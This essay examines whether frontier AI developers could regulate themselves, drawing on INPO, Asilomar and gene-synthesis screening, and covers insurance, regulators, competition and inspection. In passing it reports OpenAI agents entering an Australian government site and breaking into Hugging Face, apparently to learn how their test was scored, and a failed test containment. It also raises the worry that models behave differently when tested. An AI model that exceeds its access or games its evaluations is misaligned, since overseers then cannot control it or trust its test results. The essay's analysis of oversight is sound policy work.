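Oil companies acted fastest on equipment. Two ventures, the Marine Well Containment Company and a group led by Helix Energy Solutions, prepared systems for capping a blown-out well. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission welcomed them but warned that they would suit only a spill like the last one.

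For safety management, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. The commission had already concluded that lobbying compromised the institute's role in setting safety standards, and by that reasoning the centre should have been placed elsewhere. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate association, so it can say a utility is badly run without undermining lobbying of its own for that utility. The three companies planning SAFA also lobby on AI law, so they would need to keep SAFA separate from that lobbying.

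Oil companies shared a reputation, but this evidently did not give them enough reason to police one another. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes an Amoco executive who complained after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 that his firm had to live with "the sins of our brothers". Yet 21 years later the industry still had no equivalent of INPO. Oil companies compete for leases and guard their drilling methods, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 served separate territories.

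### Whether one AI company's accident hurts the others

Nuclear utilities had the clearest shared risk, because an accident at one plant could close the rest. The scientists at Asilomar shared a fear of legislation, and makers of synthetic DNA feared that one misused order would discredit them all.

Barnett and King measured this kind of harm among US chemical companies. An accident at one firm hurt its rivals, and hurt them more after a major crisis had changed how people saw the industry. This harm shrank after Responsible Care began. Since King and Lenox found that members cut their emissions no faster than other firms, the programme may have done more to protect the industry's reputation than to protect people living near its plants. This weakens the case for relying on shared reputation to keep firms honest, because a scheme that reassures the public also reduces the pressure on its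 members.

The strongest evidence that one frontier AI company's failure can hurt the others comes from regulation. After one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website, Australia announced duties for frontier companies, not just OpenAI. The White House likewise asked companies with quite different records to make the same promises in its accord.

The effect on sales is less clear. Trout points out that people can judge the everyday reliability of competing AI products fairly well, so a chatbot's fabrications mainly damage its own maker. Business customers find it harder to predict the effects of using a model widely, and nobody has yet seen how customers would react to a catastrophe. They might abandon AI, as the public turned against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, or they might change supplier. A company that expects to gain its rival's customers has less reason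 to help the rival avoid an accident.

Even companies that don't want to free-ride would benefit from checking one another's judgement. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse: if several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the most mistaken of them decides for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40%, compared with 14% for three developers. Sharing test results could help the mistaken developer see its error before release.

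Frontier AI therefore partly meets this condition. If one company has an accident, the others can expect to face new regulation too, but they won't necessarily lose customers.

### What insurers can price

INPO's reports affect what utilities pay for insurance. According to Trout, the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, sells only to INPO members, so a utility that left INPO would lose its NEIL cover. Neither the Asilomar scientists nor the IGSC had anything similar.

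AI companies buy insurance, and by late 2025 start-ups and established insurers were selling policies specifically for AI products. But these covered small and medium losses, such as a customer's claim over a model's error. Ordinary commercial policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe, and some insurers were adding exclusions for AI.

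The size of the largest AI companies is another obstacle. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a claim of that size themselves. An insurer's refusal to cover them would not stop them from operating unless the law or their customers required insurance.

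Trout wants the law to require insurance, but only for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. He would encourage the main developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters and vote on who runs it, so each has a motive and a means to restrain the others. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone because its competitors would benefit too.

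Suppose a developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and a safety programme costing $40 million a year would cut this to 0.2%. An insurer that charged the expected loss, with nothing for its own costs, would ask $100 million without the programme and $40 million with it. The developer would save $20 million a year by running the programme. But if the insurer could not tell which developers ran it, it would have to charge them all the same, and dropping the programme would save $40 million. (These figures are invented too.)

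A mutual insurer needs inspectors and a way to estimate rare risks. Trout thinks insurers can price a known danger even when they are unsure how likely it is, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. He also acknowledges that insurers sometimes help clients avoid blame rather than prevent accidents, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information secret. No insurer can compensate anyone for human extinction, although precautions against smaller disasters might also make extinction less likely.

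Nuclear history gives mixed support to the proposal. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer, and in 1975 Congress had made reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident. Despite both measures, utilities founded INPO and NEIL only after the accident. Trout takes this as evidence that a mutual with premiums paid in advance works better than other arrangements, but it may equally show that utilities did not take the risk seriously until the accident.

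### Whether a regulator stands behind the rules

INPO could rely on the NRC's power to close a plant. King and Lenox write that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason than other members to protect a member or to use a penalty against a competitor, but they need enough information to judge what the member did.

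Self-regulation had weaker government backing in the other cases. After Asilomar, the NIH could withdraw research grants but could not penalize companies that had no grants. The IGSC had no backstop regulator for screening, and the federal policy of November 2026 will place the main penalties on buyers rather than suppliers when it takes full effect in 2027.

Whether frontier AI developers face a credible threat of government action depends on the country. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order a model's withdrawal, powers close to the NRC's. In the United States, officials showed with Fable 5 that they could force a model offline, but they used export controls designed for other purposes, so companies cannot easily predict when they would do so again. A power that officials have rarely used may not change companies' behavior much at first, since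 Peach Bottom's managers had reason to doubt that the NRC would act until it did.

### Who belongs, and how hard they compete

Every operator of a US commercial reactor needs a licence, so INPO has always been able to identify every company that should be a member. The field represented at Asilomar was small enough for most leading researchers to know one another. The IGSC began with five companies in a market that later grew to more than 700 suppliers, most of which never joined.

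For now, frontier AI looks closer to nuclear power than to biotechnology, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. Most of the American ones signed the White House accord. But no licence defines the group, foreign developers are outside it, and it may be hard to decide who should belong.

The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest duties if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains how a developer could stay below such a limit. A model can get better results by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer. For example, an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train into a model might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does this extra work when it is used. A company could then sell a frontier ability while its model stayed below the EU's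 limit, although the European Commission can still designate a model based on its abilities. Other people can also modify published models or connect them to tools, so their conduct matters as well as that of the company that trained the model.

AI differs most from nuclear power, the industry INPO was founded to inspect, in how strongly its companies compete. King and Lenox list limited economic competition among the reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. Biologists in 1975 competed for discoveries, and a few universities were already considering patents, but most biologists would keep their salaries if a project was delayed by a few months. DNA makers compete on price and delivery time, so the cost of screening worried them.

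AI companies race to release better models, and some are start-ups that spend far more than they earn. Trout argues that such a company fears falling behind more than it fears a rare disaster, because investors may abandon it within months if growth stalls. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should get higher priority. The survey shows widespread concern, but not how much each company should spend on safety.

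Competition does not always make an industry less safe. Hausman found fewer safety incidents at US reactors after they passed to companies that sold power on the open market, because those owners lost more money whenever a reactor stopped. An AI company would have a similar motive if unsafe behaviour reliably took its product off the market, as happened to Anthropic for two weeks in June 2026. But nuclear owners had little to gain from being first to run a new kind of reactor, and they all answered to the NRC. An AI company can earn money from an early release long before anyone discovers the model's flaws.

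*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes raises the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when competitors are closely matched. A shared safety programme might therefore need to limit releases as well as improve precautions, but limits on release carry the greatest antitrust risk.

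### Measuring safety and getting inside

INPO used written standards for each area of a plant's work and tracked shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses. These measures did not reveal the hole at Davis-Besse, but they let inspectors compare plants. The Asilomar conference set four levels of containment, based largely on guesses about risk. DNA companies can test their software on known sequences of concern, and since 2025 they have had a NIST comparison of screening tools.

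Frontier AI has no comparable set of measures for its worst risks. Developers can test whether a model explains how to make a weapon or finds flaws in software, but they have not agreed on what score would make it too dangerous to release, and the White House accord did not specify one.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing the safety case from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI company might argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a virus, and attach the results of trials with amateurs. Critics could then challenge the argument or the trials. This would make disagreements easier to examine, but reviewers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

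Testing an AI model also raises a problem that testing reactor equipment does not. A pump works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a model's behaviour may depend on what it can work out about the test. If so, a good result may be weak evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face appear to have been trying to learn how their test was scored. Nuclear operators can also behave better during an INPO visit, but INPO's staff have spent decades learning to recognise this.

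Inspection is technically possible. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring models in use, verifying what is running, or enforcing limits. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. But he assumed in his ratings that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the methods was adequate against a company with a state's resources that wanted to deceive inspectors. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings are partly one researcher's judgement, although a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

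The main obstacle is that AI companies decide which outsiders see their models. A nuclear utility, by contrast, must admit NRC inspectors, and INPO membership requires it to admit INPO's teams as well. AI companies may also use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and Kierans and colleagues warn that during this period models may help to build their successors without regulators seeing it. Amodei's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators would help, but Anthropic could withdraw it, as it withdrew its pledge to pause.

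Peer inspection would be even harder. INPO's borrowed inspectors take useful ideas back to their own plants, but an engineer from Google who examined an unreleased OpenAI model would take home trade secrets. Hatz describes research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies would probably need inspectors who don't work for any of them.

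### The four cases side by side

The table applies the four questions about accountability to frontier AI and the earlier cases. The Asilomar column describes the agreement reached in February 1975, before the NIH took over. It mainly concerns academic scientists, while the other columns concern companies.

| | INPO | Asilomar | IGSC | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | INPO, with its members | The organisers, with a vote of participants | Member companies | Mostly each company; legislators in the EU |
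| Who checks compliance? | INPO staff and people from other plants | Nobody | Mainly each company | Each company and evaluators it admits; regulators in the EU |
| Who sees the results? | The utility, its insurer and, for scores, other chief executives | Nobody had a duty to report any | Mainly each company | The company, and others if it publishes; regulators in the EU |
| What happens to one that fails? | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible suspension; the NRC can close the plant | Colleagues' disapproval | No legal penalty for failing to screen | No penalty under the US accord; fines or withdrawal in the EU |

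Outside Europe, the frontier AI column most resembles the IGSC's, because companies largely write their own rules and check their own compliance. The resemblance is closer than the small number of AI companies would suggest, because a small industry is easier to organise but still needs someone to do it.

### The dispute over the nuclear and Asilomar comparisons

Trout thinks the frontier AI industry could follow the nuclear industry's example. He argues that AI companies already share a reputation, and that a mandatory mutual insurer could build on this by making them share the cost of accidents and inspecting them all. He sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible starting point, but one with "a very long way to go". He also thinks companies might benefit, since an AI disaster could destroy public trust and investment for years. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so his confidence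 in insurance deserves some scepticism, but his account of the nuclear industry does not depend on that confidence.

Kierans and colleagues examine nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and they also regard nuclear power as the closest to AI because it makes a useful product but an accident could cost more than the owner can pay. They distinguish this comparison from the more familiar one between AI and nuclear weapons.

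Many objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology concern weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and most of the areas they cover involve arms races, strategy or international treaties. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. The last two objections apply less to a comparison with INPO, which also deals with private companies and does not have to search for hidden plants.

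Other objections to comparing AI with nuclear reactors do hold. Experts disagree about AI's risks far more than engineers disagree about the risks of a meltdown. Nuclear plants run for decades, so a lesson from one can help another years later. An AI company may replace a model within months, and a fault found in the old model may not occur in the new one. An AI company can also publish a model for anyone to run, which a reactor's owner cannot do with a reactor.

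Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that when a policy worked for nuclear power but would fail for AI, explaining why it would fail shows what AI policy needs instead. On this view, INPO is more useful as a list of requirements than as a design to copy. This claim is much weaker than Trout's, and it gives no reason to expect AI companies to succeed at self-regulation.

Nuclear technology did not produce good self-regulation by itself. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Yet Japanese utilities ran similar reactors to utilities that regulated themselves well, and had as much to lose from an accident. An AI company could similarly complete every document its safety policy requires while its staff avoid asking the most worrying question.

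The Asilomar comparison appeals to people who want AI researchers to pause before a disaster. Biologists did this in 1974 without a regulator, and nearly all seem to have complied. But Berg stressed that the scientists who met in 1975 mostly worked in public institutions. They could speak against their own experiments without harming an employer's share price, whereas the people best placed to judge frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them.

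The biologists at Asilomar also expected to have weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, so they could accept precautions without giving up their research. AI developers have tried to contain risky tests too, but OpenAI's closed environment failed in July 2026, and a model that cannot reach other computers can't do much of what customers want. Until someone finds a form of containment that leaves models more useful, developers would give up more under an AI pause than biologists did under the Asilomar rules.

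### What the law could supply

Legislation alone could supply several of the missing conditions. Legislators could require frontier developers to hold a licence, which would settle who has to belong to a safety body, and could give inspectors a right of entry that a company cannot withdraw. They could also give an agency clear power to stop a release and make developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as reactor owners do.

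Courts might provide some of the penalty for breaching a voluntary code without new legislation. Kierans and colleagues argue that judges in US negligence cases can already use voluntary standards to help decide what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, since a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. An industry therefore cannot protect itself simply by agreeing on low standards. But joining a safety programme can also help a careless company look diligent in court, so a code will improve conduct only if judges examine what the company did as well as which programme it joined.

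A law can make rivalry less harmful without ending it. If every developer selling in the United States had to pass the same test, none could gain American customers by skipping it. Foreign developers that skipped the test could still gain customers elsewhere, and developers would still want to pass first. Congress could limit competition more directly, as states did when they gave electric utilities local monopolies, but customers would pay more for AI and have fewer models to choose from.

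Compulsory insurance has a similar limit. The law can require a company to buy a policy, but the insurer still won't know how likely an unprecedented accident is. Legislation also can't create the professional standards that nuclear managers came to share through years of inspections and meetings, or recover a model's weights once people around the world have copied them.

Reliable measures of safety also depend on research, although legally required reports can provide the data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Similar reports from AI companies would have to cover close calls as well as disasters, under definitions that the companies did not choose. Researchers could then compare members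 of a body such as SAFA with developers outside it.
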